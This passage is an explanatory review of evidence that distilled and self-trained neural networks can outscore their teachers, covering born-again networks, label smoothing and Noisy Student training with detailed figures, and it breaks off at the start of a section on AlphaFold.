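# Evidence that distilled and self-trained models can surpass their teachers

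## Teachers, students and what counts as surpassing

Knowledge distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Engineers use it mostly to save money, by building one large, accurate, slow model, training a small one to reproduce its answers, and running the small one for the public. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) named the method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* and credited Rich Caruana and his collaborators with an earlier version that compressed a large group of models into a single small one. The student usually performs a little worse than the teacher, but occasionally it performs better.

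Some proposals for governing AI would forbid using AI to improve AI, and a student model that outperforms its teacher looks like an example of this. A rule could adopt a student-exceeds-teacher test, which would count training on AI output as capability growth whenever the student scores higher than its teacher. How sensible this test would be depends on why the student scores higher.

### How a student trains

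A classifier that sorts photographs into BMWs, garbage trucks and carrots (categories from an example in Hinton and colleagues' paper) can be trained on photographs that people have already labelled. The classifier is a neural network, in effect a very long formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. It turns the pixels of a photograph into one score per category, then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 100%. The parameters start out random. For each labelled photograph, a training program measures how far the network's probabilities are from the label and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce that distance. The usual measure of distance, or loss, is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct answer. The developers then test the network on photographs they held back from training, and its accuracy is the share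 it gets right.

A hard label for a photograph of a BMW sets a target of 100% BMW and 0% for every other category. A soft label is the full set of probabilities that a trained teacher produces for the same photograph, say 90% BMW, 9% garbage truck and 1% carrot. Suppose that the student, partway through training, gives 88%, 2% and 10%. A training step on the hard label pushes BMW up and both other categories down. A step on the soft label also pushes BMW up a little and carrot down, but it pushes garbage truck up towards 9%. Unlike the hard label, the soft label shows that a BMW looks more like a garbage truck than like a carrot.

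Accurate teachers often put nearly all their probability on one category, so the small probabilities hardly affect the loss. To increase their effect, Hinton and colleagues divided the teacher's scores by a number T, the temperature, before converting them to probabilities. At T = 2, the 90/9/1 above becomes roughly 70/22/7. The student trains at the same temperature and uses T = 1 afterward.

Developers can also use the teacher's labels and the correct ones together. The combined loss is a weighted average:

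ξ × (loss against the teacher's label) + (1 − ξ) × (loss against the correct label)

With ξ = 0 this is ordinary training, and with ξ = 1 the student trains only on the teacher's outputs. Hinton and colleagues generally got their best results with some weight on the correct labels, but considerably less than on the teacher's. Correct answers obtained independently of the teacher are usually called ground truth.

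In self-distillation, the student has the same design and size as the teacher, so it is no cheaper to run. In *Born-Again Neural Networks*, Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues (2018) trained each student from new random parameters on the outputs of its already trained teacher. Language model researchers now also use the term when one model is both teacher and student, and the teacher copy gets extra material in its prompt, such as a worked solution. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) defines it this way.

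Self-training is used when labels are scarce. In *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*, Xie, Luong and colleagues (2019) train a teacher on labelled images, use it to label unlabelled ones, and train a student on both sets. The teacher's labels are called pseudo-labels because training treats them as if they were correct. A hard pseudo-label records only the most probable class, while a soft one records the probability of each class. If the teacher gives an oddly shaped yellow BMW a 55% probability of being a garbage truck and 44% of being a BMW, the hard pseudo-label is "garbage truck", which is wrong. The soft one still favours "garbage truck" but keeps the 44% probability for BMW.

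All of this also applies to language models, which are classifiers that assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) at each step. The teacher's probabilities are soft labels, and the text it writes is a sequence of hard labels. If a company releases only its model's text, outsiders can train only on hard labels.

### A perfect copy gains nothing

Training pushes the student towards the teacher's outputs. If it succeeded completely, the student would give the teacher's answer to every question, right or wrong, and get the same score. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) argue in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* that when a student of identical design beats its teacher, the distillation has failed in its aim of matching the teacher. They distinguish fidelity, how closely the student's predictions match the teacher's, from generalization, how well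 the student does on new examples.

Suppose the teacher classifies 900 of 1,000 test photographs correctly, and the student gives the same answer as the teacher on 940 of the 1,000. Among the other 60, there might be 40 where only the student is right, 15 where only the teacher is right, and 5 where both are wrong in different ways. The student then scores 925. A student that agrees with its teacher on 99% of the test can score at most one percentage point higher or lower. *Following the Teacher's Footsteps* (2026) formalizes this idea as a condition that the student's lead on the inputs where it does better must outweigh its shortfall on the inputs where the teacher does better.

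Stanton and colleagues tested how a student's fidelity to its teacher relates to its accuracy. They trained a small network on only 200 handwritten digits, reaching 84% to 86% accuracy, and then distilled it into a network of the same design using 60,000 digits and up to about 700,000 further images of handwritten characters. With enough images, the student matched the teacher on over 99% of test digits, and its accuracy was the same within the variation between runs. On CIFAR-100, a harder set of small photographs in a hundred categories, a student of the same design as its teacher beat it when trained on the original images alone. When the researchers added artificial images to help the student copy the teacher, agreement went up and accuracy went down. They then used an average of three networks as the teacher. This teacher was clearly better than any student they could train alone, and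 copying it more closely slightly improved the student's accuracy. So differing from the teacher helps a student only when the teacher has little to offer that the student would not learn by itself.

The link is looser for language models. Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, distilled models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and found that, on mathematical reasoning, a student's accuracy had no statistically significant correlation with how often it agreed with its teacher. This is weak evidence, but it is consistent with students improving without becoming replicas of their teachers.

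*Beyond the Teacher* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a toy model to show how a partly distilled student can beat its teacher. A task requires two correct decisions in a row. The teacher makes each one correctly 83% of the time, so it completes the task 0.83 × 0.83 = 68.9% of the time. The student starts at 99% on the first decision and 10% on the second, so it completes the task 9.9% of the time. Distillation quickly raises its accuracy on the second decision towards 83% and only slowly lowers its accuracy on the first. For a while the student has nearly 99% on the first and 83% on the second, and its success rate reaches 82%. As distillation continues, its accuracy on the first decision also falls to 83%, and its success rate settles at the teacher's 68.9%. The researchers chose the speeds of the two changes for illustration.

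Their experiments with real models show the same rise and fall. A small student from Google's Gemma family was trained on simulated household tasks, with a much larger Gemma model scoring its actions. The student's success rate rose from 16.5% to a peak of 82.8%, then fell to 73.7% by the end, compared with 68.9% for the teacher. At its peak, it solved more than half of the tasks that the teacher usually failed. That peak was the best of many evaluations, chosen afterward from results on the test tasks, so 73.7% is the safer figure for what ordinary distillation achieved, and it is still about five points above the teacher.

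### What the student may have that the teacher lacked

Imperfect copying explains how a student can differ from its teacher, but not why the differences should be improvements on balance. There is no settled theory of that. *Knowledge Distillation and Student-Teacher Learning for Visual Intelligence*, a survey by Wang and Yoon (2020), found no agreed account of how knowledge passes from teacher to student, and *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) still reported a lack of consensus. In many cases, though, the student had something extra that the teacher lacked.

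The most obvious extra information a student can get is correct labels. A student trained on the combined loss learns from ground truth as well as the teacher's outputs, and Hinton and colleagues found that a student too small to match its teacher exactly does better if its errors lean towards the correct answer. These labels are new information only if the teacher didn't train on them, and it often did. In self-training, the student gets extra data instead, training on the teacher's labelled images plus a far larger set that the teacher has annotated.

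The student may also be the better network, because it is larger or has abilities from pretraining, the long first phase in which a language model learns to predict ordinary text. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained strong pretrained models on the labels of much weaker ones, and the strong models outscored their supervisors. The researchers explain this as elicitation, meaning that the weak labels only have to bring out what the student can already do.

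Another possible addition is a checker that discards bad outputs before the student trains on them. In *Self-Verified Distillation*, Lee and Liang (2026) gave a language model questions without answers and had it write up to eight solutions to each. The same model then judged every solution under three different instructions (one of them checked the facts), up to five times each, and a solution went into the training set only if every judgement was favourable. A model with 4 billion parameters trained on the solutions that passed gained 16.7 percentage points on held-out mathematics problems and 8.3 on programming. When Lee and Liang skipped the filter on programming questions, the trained model did worse than the original. The method uses no outside information about the right answers, and it relies on the model being better at judging solutions than at writing them.

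It also takes a great deal of computation, which can itself improve results. Hinton and colleagues trained ten speech recognisers of the same design and averaged their predictions. The average classified 61.1% of short slices of sound correctly, compared with 58.9% for a single network of that design. A single student trained on the average reached 60.8%. The student therefore surpassed its teacher if the teacher is taken to be a single network, but fell slightly short if the teacher is the average of all ten.

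### Four comparisons

"Better" therefore needs a reference point, and four are in use.

- The teacher. This is the comparison that gives the phenomenon its name.
- The no-teacher baseline: the same student design, trained or prompted without the teacher's outputs. Only this comparison can show whether the teacher contributed anything.
- The strong ceiling: the score the student reaches when it trains on ground truth instead of a weak teacher's labels. Burns and colleagues measure progress towards it as the performance gap recovered, or PGR, which is (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher). A PGR of 0 means that the student did no better than the weak teacher, and 1 means that it reached the ceiling.
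- The best model that already exists, whoever built it.

The baseline and the ceiling are the same model when the student design is trained without a teacher, on ground truth for the examples the teacher would have labelled. They differ for a pretrained model, where the baseline may be just the model with a well-written prompt.

The scores below are invented, on a test with a maximum of 100.

| Student | Its score | Teacher | No-teacher baseline | Strong ceiling | Best existing model | It beats |
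|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 88 | 92 | 80 | 86 | 92 | baseline, ceiling |
| B | 76 | 60 | 72 | 84 | 92 | teacher, baseline |
| C | 78 | 70 | 81 | 85 | 92 | teacher |
| D | 94 | 92 | 90 | 93 | 92 | all four |

Student A is an ordinary compressed version of the best available model. It scores below its teacher but was still well worth training. It also exceeds the "ceiling", which is possible because soft labels can be more informative than correct hard labels. Student B benefited from its weak teacher, with a PGR of 16/24, or 67%. Student C has a PGR of 53%, but the same model scored three points higher without a teacher. Only Student D does something on this test that no earlier model could do.

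Real results split in the same way. In Hinton and colleagues' digit experiment, the large teacher made 67 errors on the test set, the small student 74, and the small network trained without a teacher 146. The student did slightly worse than the teacher but much better than the baseline. Part of that margin comes from a weak baseline. The small network was trained without the regularization (measures against memorising the training set) used for the large one, so 146 is probably not the best it could have done.

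A student that improves on average can also get worse on some examples. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) covers models that sort the sprays of particles produced in collider experiments. Distillation removed many more mistakes than it added. But on some sprays, a student trained without a teacher already did better than the teacher, and on those sprays distillation pulled the student towards the teacher's errors.

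A student can outperform its teacher without outperforming a model trained without one, and the result can also depend on the training budget. Busbridge and colleagues distilled language models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, and some students predicted text better than their teachers did. When a teacher already existed, distillation also beat ordinary training on real text, but only up to an amount of computation that grows with the size of the student. Given enough data or computation for both, distillation could not produce a better model than ordinary training. *Two Mathematical Models of Knowledge Distillation* (Xie, Schmidt and Duchi, 2026) proves a version of this for two simple kinds of model. In both, training with and without the teacher leads to the same final solution, but the student reaches it sooner with the teacher's labels because they are less noisy than individual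 correct labels. If that holds more widely, a student's lead over its no-teacher baseline may depend more on when the developers stopped training than on what the student could eventually do.

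## Students identical to their teachers: born-again networks

A student may beat its teacher because it is larger or trains on more data. Furlanello and colleagues ruled out both explanations by giving their students, which they called born-again networks, the same design, data and training schedule as their teachers. The students started from different random parameters.

The comparison is unusually clean because the teacher, which has the same design as the student and trains on the labels alone, is also the no-teacher baseline. A student that beats its teacher therefore beats that baseline too. The only extra resource the student needs is computation for a second training run.

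For one training example, let pᵢ be the probability that the teacher gives to category i, and qᵢ the probability that the student gives to it. The student's loss is

L = −Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ

This is ordinary cross-entropy with the teacher's probabilities in place of the correct label. In the combined loss, ξ and the temperature are both 1. In a second version, the researchers added the usual loss on the correct label.

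### Gains and failures

The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-100 test images that each network misclassified. All the networks are DenseNets, an image-recognition design in which each layer receives the outputs of the layers before it. The numbers in their names describe depth and width. The smallest network is at the top.

| Network | Teacher | Student | Second student | Student with labels added | Confidence weights only | Shuffled probabilities |
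|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-112-33 | 18.25 | 16.95 | 17.61 | 17.68 | 17.84 | 17.84 |
| DenseNet-90-60 | 17.69 | 16.69 | 16.62 | 16.93 | 17.42 | 17.43 |
| DenseNet-80-80 | 17.16 | 16.36 | 16.26 | 16.50 | 17.16 | 16.84 |
| DenseNet-80-120 | 16.87 | 16.00 | 16.13 | 16.41 | 17.12 | 16.34 |

All four students outperformed their teachers, by 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points. Students trained on both the teacher's outputs and the correct labels did worse than those trained on the outputs alone, but still better than their teachers.

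The "second student" has the same teacher and design as the first but a different random seed. The two students are within 0.13 points of each other for three of the designs, but 0.66 apart for the smallest, which is half of the better student's gain. Furlanello and colleagues point out that the smallest student, at 16.95%, nearly matches the largest teacher, at 16.87%, with about an eighth of the parameters. The other student of the same small teacher, at 17.61%, is much further from it.

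They also tried Wide-ResNets, an older family of image networks. Three of four students improved, and the fourth went from 20.88% to 20.93%.

Results were weaker on CIFAR-10, a similar but easier set with ten categories. Five of eight students improved on their teachers, with the largest gain reducing the error from 3.81% to 3.50%. The other three, the largest Wide-ResNet and the two largest DenseNets, did slightly worse, with errors rising from 3.77% to 3.86%, from 3.48% to 3.49% and from 3.37% to 3.54%. Furlanello and colleagues describe the students' CIFAR-10 error as systematically lower than or equal to the teachers', but their own figures contradict this. The test set has 10,000 images, so the largest gain amounts to 31 images and the largest loss to 17.

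The method also worked on two language models, which the researchers trained on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average cross-entropy loss per word. A perplexity of 80 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 80 equally likely words. From teacher to student, perplexity fell from 80.05 to 76.97 for a model with 19 million parameters and from 71.87 to 68.56 for one with 52 million. But the language models only improved when they trained on the true next words as well as the teacher's probabilities. Furlanello and colleagues suggest that this is because the CIFAR teachers classify practically all of their training images correctly, so their outputs already contain the labels, whereas the language models were far from fitting their training text.

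They also trained second and third generations, with inconsistent further gains.

### Confidence or resemblance

Hinton and colleagues had attributed the benefit of soft labels to dark knowledge, the information these labels carry about resemblances between categories. Furlanello and colleagues considered another explanation, that soft labels may help simply by reducing the influence of examples on which the teacher has low confidence, such as ambiguous or mislabelled photographs. On each example, training pushes the score of category i in proportion to pᵢ − qᵢ, where pᵢ is the target probability and qᵢ is the student's. With a hard label, the push on the correct category is 1 − q. If the teacher gives that category only 60%, the push shrinks to 0.6 − q.

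They ran two ablations, experiments that each remove one ingredient, to distinguish between these explanations. The last two columns of the table show the results.

In the first, confidence weighted by teacher max (CWTM), they kept only the teacher's highest probability for each image. The student trained on the correct hard labels, with each image weighted by that probability, so one on which the teacher was 90% confident counted twice as much as one on which it was 45% confident. Two students beat the teacher, one tied and one did worse. Furlanello and colleagues count this as three improvements out of four. Averaged over the four designs, error fell by 0.11 points, compared with 0.99 for the full method, so weighting is unlikely to explain the gain. But this is not a very hard test of the idea, because teachers that classify nearly every training image correctly are probably confident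 about nearly all of them, which would make the weights almost equal.

The second, dark knowledge with permuted predictions (DKPP), left the teacher's highest probability where it was and shuffled the rest among the other categories. A soft label of 90% BMW, 9% garbage truck and 1% carrot could become 90% BMW, 1% garbage truck and 9% carrot. The student can no longer learn that a BMW looks like a garbage truck, but it still learns how confident the teacher was and how unevenly it spread the remaining probability. All four students still beat their teachers, by 0.38 points on average, which suggests that resemblance between categories is not the only source of the gain.

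Shuffling removed more than half of the gain, so resemblance probably matters too. The evidence is thin, because the 0.66-point gap between the two students of the smallest teacher is larger than most of the differences in these columns.

### Teachers of a different design

Furlanello and colleagues also had Wide-ResNets teach DenseNet-90-60, which reaches 17.69% error when it trains on labels.

| Wide-ResNet teacher's error | DenseNet student's error | Student minus its no-teacher baseline (17.69) |
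|---|---|---|
| 30.05 | 24.93 | +7.24 |
| 25.32 | 18.49 | +0.80 |
| 20.88 | 17.52 | −0.17 |
| 19.08 | 16.79 | −0.90 |

Every student beat its teacher, by 2.3 to 6.8 points. The first two would have done better without a teacher, and the third gained less than the usual variation between runs. Only the last clearly benefited from its teacher. That teacher was 1.4 points worse than the DenseNet trained on labels, but it helped almost as much as a teacher identical to the student. With the identical teacher, the DenseNet student reached 16.69% error.

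In the other direction, a DenseNet-90-60 teacher trained six residual networks. Each beat the same design trained on labels, by 1.3 to 2.5 points. Four also beat the teacher, although none of the six designs could match it when trained on labels. However, these students had the unusual advantage of receiving some of the teacher's parameters as well as its outputs, because they took over its first and last layers, which stayed fixed during training.

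A later experiment again shows how much the baseline matters. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) took teachers already trained on a very large image collection and retrained only their final layer for a new task. On photographs of cars, the teacher scored 55.0%, the distilled student 73.8%, and the same student design trained on labels 70.2%. On photographs of food, the teacher scored 70.8% and the distilled student 75.1%, but training on labels gave 81.8%. The student surpassed its teacher on both tasks, but distillation beat training on labels only on cars.

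### Label smoothing as a rival explanation

Even a very inaccurate teacher can improve its student. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation via Label Smoothing Regularization*, Yuan, Tay and colleagues (2019) trained ResNet18 for a single pass through the CIFAR-100 images, reaching 15.48% accuracy. Using it as a teacher raised the accuracy of MobileNetV2, a small network, from 68.38% to 70.65%. A fully trained ResNet18, with 75.87% accuracy, raised the same student to 71.05%, so the barely trained teacher provided about 85% of the benefit of the fully trained one. The students also trained on the correct labels, which explains why the barely trained teacher did little harm but not why it helped.

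Yuan and colleagues' explanation is label smoothing, an older technique that needs no teacher. It takes a small share α of the probability away from the correct label and spreads it evenly over all K categories:

target = (1 − α) × correct label + α × 1/K

With three categories and α = 0.1, a photograph of a BMW gets a target of 93.3% BMW, 3.3% garbage truck and 3.3% carrot. This discourages the network from becoming extremely confident, which often improves its accuracy on new images. The target in distillation, at a temperature of 1 and with correct labels mixed in, is

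target = (1 − α) × correct label + α × teacher's probabilities

The two formulas differ only in the last term. At high temperatures even that difference shrinks, because the teacher's probabilities become nearly uniform. On this view, a student improves because its targets are soft, and what the teacher knows matters much less.

To test this, Yuan and colleagues replaced the teacher with a formula that assigns 99% probability to the correct category and divides the rest evenly, then softened the result with a temperature of at least 20. On CIFAR-100, MobileNetV2 gained 2.50 points from this artificial teacher, 2.58 from a trained copy of itself and 2.67 from ResNet18. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, four networks gained between 0.28 and 0.64 points when each learned from a trained copy of itself.

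Ordinary label smoothing did less well. It improved MobileNetV2 by only 0.94 points, about a third of the gain from a real teacher, but it improved ResNet18 by 1.39 points, slightly more than the 1.32 from a real teacher. So even in Yuan and colleagues' own results, label smoothing accounts for the whole effect in some networks and a minority of it in others.

Other experiments suggest that the teacher's knowledge does matter. Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, found that teachers trained with label smoothing produce worse students, even when smoothing makes the teachers more accurate. This is hard to explain if students benefit only from the softness of their targets. *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation* (2021) trained every teacher with smoothing and found that more accurate teachers generally produced better students,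 until the student's design limited its accuracy.

Two studies from 2025 re-examined the question and came to opposite conclusions. Lanzillotta and colleagues compared the methods on the full CIFAR-100 training set. Training on labels gave 74.4% accuracy. Label smoothing added 0.47 ± 0.41 points, and distillation added 2.12 ± 0.24. They consider the label-smoothing explanation disproved. Their largest gains came from students that saw only part of the data. With a tenth of the images, distillation added 25.5 points and smoothing added 0.4. But the teacher in that comparison had trained on all the images, so its outputs gave the student indirect access to ten times as much data. A born-again student trains on the same data as its teacher, so only the full-set comparison applies to it.

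Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, trained over 4,000 networks on images, sound and text, more than half of them to study self-distillation. For each distilled student they trained a control with the same loss, but replaced the teacher's probabilities with an even spread over all categories. At a temperature of 1 this is exactly label smoothing, with α as high as 0.9. The control often improved the most, even though it received no information from any teacher. They conclude that distillation is mainly a form of regularization whose effect depends on the data.

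These findings conflict less than they seem to. Mason-Williams and colleagues did not use CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, the datasets on which Lanzillotta and colleagues compared distillation with smoothing. They also kept the temperature at 1 in most experiments, while Lanzillotta and colleagues tuned it for each dataset. Most likely, soft targets alone often produce some gain, and on CIFAR-100 the teacher's probabilities add a further gain. This fits Furlanello and colleagues' shuffling experiment, in which part of the gain remained.

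### Where the copy differs from the original

A student that copies its teacher perfectly gains nothing. Stanton and colleagues studied how far born-again students differ from their teachers, and why, using ResNet-20, a small network that correctly classifies about 70.5% of CIFAR-100 test images. The students gave the same answer as the teacher on only about 77% of test images.

More training barely increased agreement. The student agreed with the teacher on 79% of its training images after 300 passes through the data and on 83% after 5,000. Starting the student from the teacher's initial random parameters made no difference to agreement on the test images. Stanton and colleagues then started students from a mixture of random parameters and the teacher's final ones. When the teacher's parameters had a quarter of the weight, the student still ended up far from the teacher, but at 37.5% or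 more it matched the teacher almost perfectly. The student can therefore match the teacher, but training from a random start leads it to a different solution.

Some of the agreement that does occur between students and teachers is not due to copying. In experiments where the teacher was an average of several networks, Stanton and colleagues also trained students on a different teacher. These students often agreed with the first teacher nearly as much as its own students did, since accurate networks are often both right and so give the same answer.

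Mason-Williams and colleagues measured agreement between student and teacher separately on the teacher's right and wrong answers. Where distillation made students more like their teachers than the controls were, agreement rose more on the teacher's mistakes than on its correct answers. This may be partly because two independently trained networks already agree on most of the questions the teacher gets right, which leaves little room for agreement to increase there. Still, the result is evidence that a student can pick up its teacher's errors, which makes an overall improvement more puzzling.

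In *On student-teacher deviations in distillation*, Nagarajan, Menon and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation of why students' differences from their teachers can be improvements on balance. Across more than 20 combinations of network and dataset, they found that students usually exaggerate their teachers' levels of confidence. Students were even less sure than their teachers about images the teachers were unsure of, and in most of the language tasks they were even surer where the teachers were already sure.

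To see how this could help, Nagarajan and colleagues gave some CIFAR-100 training images wrong labels. Neural networks tend to learn broad patterns before the quirks of individual examples, so the teacher had low confidence on the mislabelled images. The student had even lower confidence on them and beat its identical teacher by about 3 points. They argue that the preference for broad patterns operates twice, once when the teacher trains on the labels and again when the student trains on the teacher's smoothed version of those labels. Theorists have proved a related result for simple models, which Xie and colleagues summarise by saying that repeated distillation acts as a strong regularizer.

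The same effect can also make students worse. Nagarajan and colleagues trained one teacher until it fitted all of its CIFAR-100 training labels and another until it fitted only half. Distillation improved students of the first teacher but harmed students of the second. On ImageNet, where a ResNet18 teacher gets only 78% of its own training images right, training an identical student purely on the teacher's outputs is also harmful. They argue that such a teacher has not fully learned some important patterns, and that distillation weakens these further.

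The remedy is to switch the student to the correct labels partway through training, which helped when the teacher had fitted its training data imperfectly but hurt when the fit was perfect. This would explain why Furlanello and colleagues' language models needed the true next words while their CIFAR-100 students did better without labels. It would also explain how Yuan and colleagues, who mixed in the correct labels, got small gains from self-distillation on ImageNet.

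## Students given more data and added noise: Noisy Student training

In Noisy Student training, Xie and colleagues gave the student tens of millions of extra photographs, a harder version of the training task and usually a larger network, none of which a born-again network gets. Their final student classified 88.4% of ImageNet's held-out photographs correctly, a record at the time, compared with 85.0% for the first teacher. Because the student had several advantages at once, the 3.4-point lead doesn't show how much the teacher's labels contributed.

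### The procedure

All the networks belong to the EfficientNet family, which runs from B0, with 5.3 million parameters, to B7, with 66 million. Xie and colleagues also built a larger network, L2, with 480 million parameters.

1. They trained a teacher, an EfficientNet-B7, on ImageNet's 1.3 million labelled photographs.
2. They took about 300 million photographs from JFT, a private Google collection, ignored the labels that came with them and removed any that also appear in the ImageNet test set. A B0 network trained on ImageNet guessed a category for each. They kept only guesses with a confidence above 30%, because the rest usually show something outside ImageNet's 1,000 categories. For each category they then took the 130,000 most confident photographs, and where there were fewer they duplicated some at random. This produced 130 million images, 81 million of them distinct.
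3. The teacher gave each of these images a soft label.
4. They trained a student at least as large as the teacher on the labelled and pseudo-labelled images together, adding noise to the student's training.
5. The student became the teacher, and they repeated the process. The 88.4% student came from the third round.

The noise has three components:

- Augmentation distorts each photograph with two randomly chosen operations, such as rotating it, shearing it or changing its colours.
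- Dropout switches off a random half of the units feeding the network's final layer at each training step.
- Stochastic depth skips whole layers at random. The last layer drops out 20% of the time, and earlier ones less often.

The teacher also trains with noise, but it labels undistorted photographs using its full network. The student has to reproduce those labels from distorted photographs with part of its network disabled.

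### How much comes from size

An L2 network trained only on ImageNet's labels reached 85.5%, half a point more than B7. Xie and colleagues therefore credit 0.5 points of the gain to the larger network and 2.9 to their training method.

The share of the gain credited to network size depends on the order in which the changes are counted. When B7 was both teacher and student for several rounds, it reached 86.9%, 1.9 points above B7 trained only on labelled images. Going from there to L2, at 88.4%, adds another 1.5 points, so in this order size accounts for nearly half of the total gain. The comparison is rough because the final L2 student saw more pseudo-labelled images per labelled one than B7 did. The order probably matters because 1.3 million labelled photographs are too few to make use of a network as large as L2, so size and extra data together improve accuracy by more than the sum of their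 separate gains.

The same question arises within a single round. Xie and colleagues gave each of three teachers one student of the same size and one a size larger. The no-teacher baseline in the last column comes from their results for networks trained on labels alone.

| Teacher | Teacher's accuracy | Student | Student's accuracy | Student's design trained on labels alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
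| B0 | 77.3 | B0 | 77.9 | 77.3 |
| B0 | 77.3 | B1 | 79.5 | 79.2 |
| B2 | 80.0 | B2 | 80.7 | 80.0 |
| B2 | 80.0 | B3 | 82.0 | 81.7 |
| B4 | 83.2 | B4 | 84.0 | 83.2 |
| B4 | 83.2 | B5 | 84.7 | 84.0 |

The larger students beat their teachers by 1.5 to 2.2 points but their own baselines by only 0.3 to 0.7, so most of their lead over the teachers comes from their larger size. The same-size students beat both their teachers and their baselines by 0.6 to 0.8 points.

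Xie and colleagues also ran a single round for all eight sizes from B0 to B7, with each network teaching a student with the same architecture. They describe the improvement as consistently around 0.8 points, but their detailed figures range from 0.8 points for B0 and B3 to 1.4 for B7.

A better teacher helps further. Students of all eight sizes scored 0.5 to 1.6 points higher when taught by the 88.4% network than when taught by a network of their own size. The best of them, a B7, reached 86.9%, 1.5 points below the teacher.

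### What the noise does

Once the student's predictions for a photograph match the teacher's, it learns nothing more from that photograph. Noise makes their predictions differ. Suppose the teacher sees a clean photograph and gives 90% BMW, 9% garbage truck and 1% carrot. An identical student sees the same photograph rotated and darkened, and gives 60%, 35% and 5%. Training raises the student's probability for BMW and lowers the others until it recognises the car in the distorted photograph as well as the teacher does in the clean one. The teacher was also trained on distorted photographs, but only on versions of the 1.3 million labelled ones.

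Dropout and stochastic depth instead train a different, thinned version of the network at every step. The teacher labels images with both switched off, so it behaves roughly like an average of all its thinned versions. Averages tend to be more accurate than single networks, as with Hinton and colleagues' ten speech recognisers, so the thinned student is copying something stronger than a single thinned network.

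To measure the effect of noise, Xie and colleagues trained B5 students of a B5 teacher and removed the noise on the pseudo-labelled images in stages. They kept it on the labelled images to separate the benefit of noise on pseudo-labels from its general benefit as regularization. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet.

| | 1.3 million extra images | 130 million extra images |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher, trained on labels alone | 83.3 | 84.0 |
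| Student with all the noise | 83.9 | 85.1 |
| Student without augmentation | 83.6 | 84.6 |
| Student without any noise | 83.2 | 84.3 |
| Student with all the noise, teacher labelling with noise | 83.7 | 84.4 |

With 130 million images, the student beat its teacher by 1.1 points when trained with noise and by 0.3 points without it, so noise accounts for most of the gain. With 1.3 million images, the student trained without noise did slightly worse than its teacher. Adding noise to the teacher while it labelled the images also lowered the student's accuracy, which fits the idea that the student benefits from copying a teacher stronger than itself.

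The columns differ in augmentation as well as in the number of images. The smaller experiment used mild augmentation, which only shifts and flips photographs, and the larger one used the strong kind described above, which is why the teachers' scores differ. The larger gain in the second column, 1.1 points against 0.6, may therefore come from more data, stronger noise or both. The table also gives a single figure for each setting with no spread between runs, and a difference of 0.1 points is only about 50 photographs.

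Xie and colleagues considered the objection that noise might help only by stopping the student from memorising the pseudo-labels. They trained on 130 million images and found no sign of memorisation in the training loss, with or without noise. They suggest that the randomness of training itself explains the 0.3-point gain that remains without noise. This is a guess, but born-again students also improve without any noise beyond what their teachers had.

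### What the extra photographs add

The student gained almost as much from a sixteenth of the 130 million images as from all of them. With B4 as both teacher and student, the full set raised accuracy from 83.2% to 84.0%, and a random sixteenth, about 8 million images, raised it to 83.9%. One 128th, about a million images, raised it to 83.4%. Xie and colleagues note that a larger network might benefit from more data.

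Noisy Student needs the correct labels. Networks from B0 to B3 trained only on the pseudo-labelled images scored 4 to 5 points below the same networks trained only on ImageNet's labels. B3, for example, scored 76.5% instead of 81.7%. Further training on the correct labels brought the pseudo-label networks back to about the level of the baseline, and only training on both sets at once clearly beat it. Xie and colleagues attribute this to the JFT photographs being very different from ImageNet's. Noisy Student's success is therefore not evidence that a model can improve by training only on its own outputs, because the student also learns from the correct labels that its teacher had.

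Because the extra photographs are so different, it also matters whether the pseudo-labels are hard or soft. Xie and colleagues sorted images by the teacher's confidence and trained students on each group separately. Both kinds of label helped when the teacher was confident. On low-confidence images, hard labels could make the student worse than the baseline, but soft labels did no damage. If an image belongs to none of the categories, a hard label still assigns it to one of them, while a soft label spreads the probability more evenly across them.

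This experiment has no true strong ceiling, since nobody has carefully labelled the 300 million photographs. The closest comparison is Big Transfer, another Google network, trained on the same photographs with the rough labels that came with them. It reached 87.5% accuracy with 928 million parameters, compared with 88.4% for the Noisy Student with 480 million. The two designs differ, so this doesn't prove that the teacher's labels were better, but they were evidently competitive with the rough ones.

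Public photographs work nearly as well as private ones. Xie and colleagues repeated the single-round experiment with YFCC100M, a public collection from which 34 million photographs passed the filter. Students from B1 to B7 scored 0.1 to 0.3 points lower than those trained with JFT.

The largest gains were on unusual photographs. On ImageNet-A, a set of images that most classifiers get wrong, L2 trained on labels alone classified 49.6% correctly, and the same network with Noisy Student training classified 83.7%. This cut the error rate by about two-thirds, compared with a fifth on ordinary ImageNet photographs. On ImageNet-C, which contains artificially blurred, fogged and otherwise damaged photographs, accuracy rose from 66.6% to 77.8%.

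Training on distorted images probably doesn't fully explain the student's gains on ImageNet-C, because the L2 network trained on labels had the same augmentation and few of the training distortions resemble those in that benchmark. The ablations measured only ordinary ImageNet accuracy, so they don't show whether the gains on hard photographs come from the noise or from the greater variety of images.

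### Protein structures

AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, was trained with almost the same method. Labels are scarce in this field. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) explain in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* that experiments have determined the shapes of around 100,000 unique proteins, while biologists know the sequences of billions.

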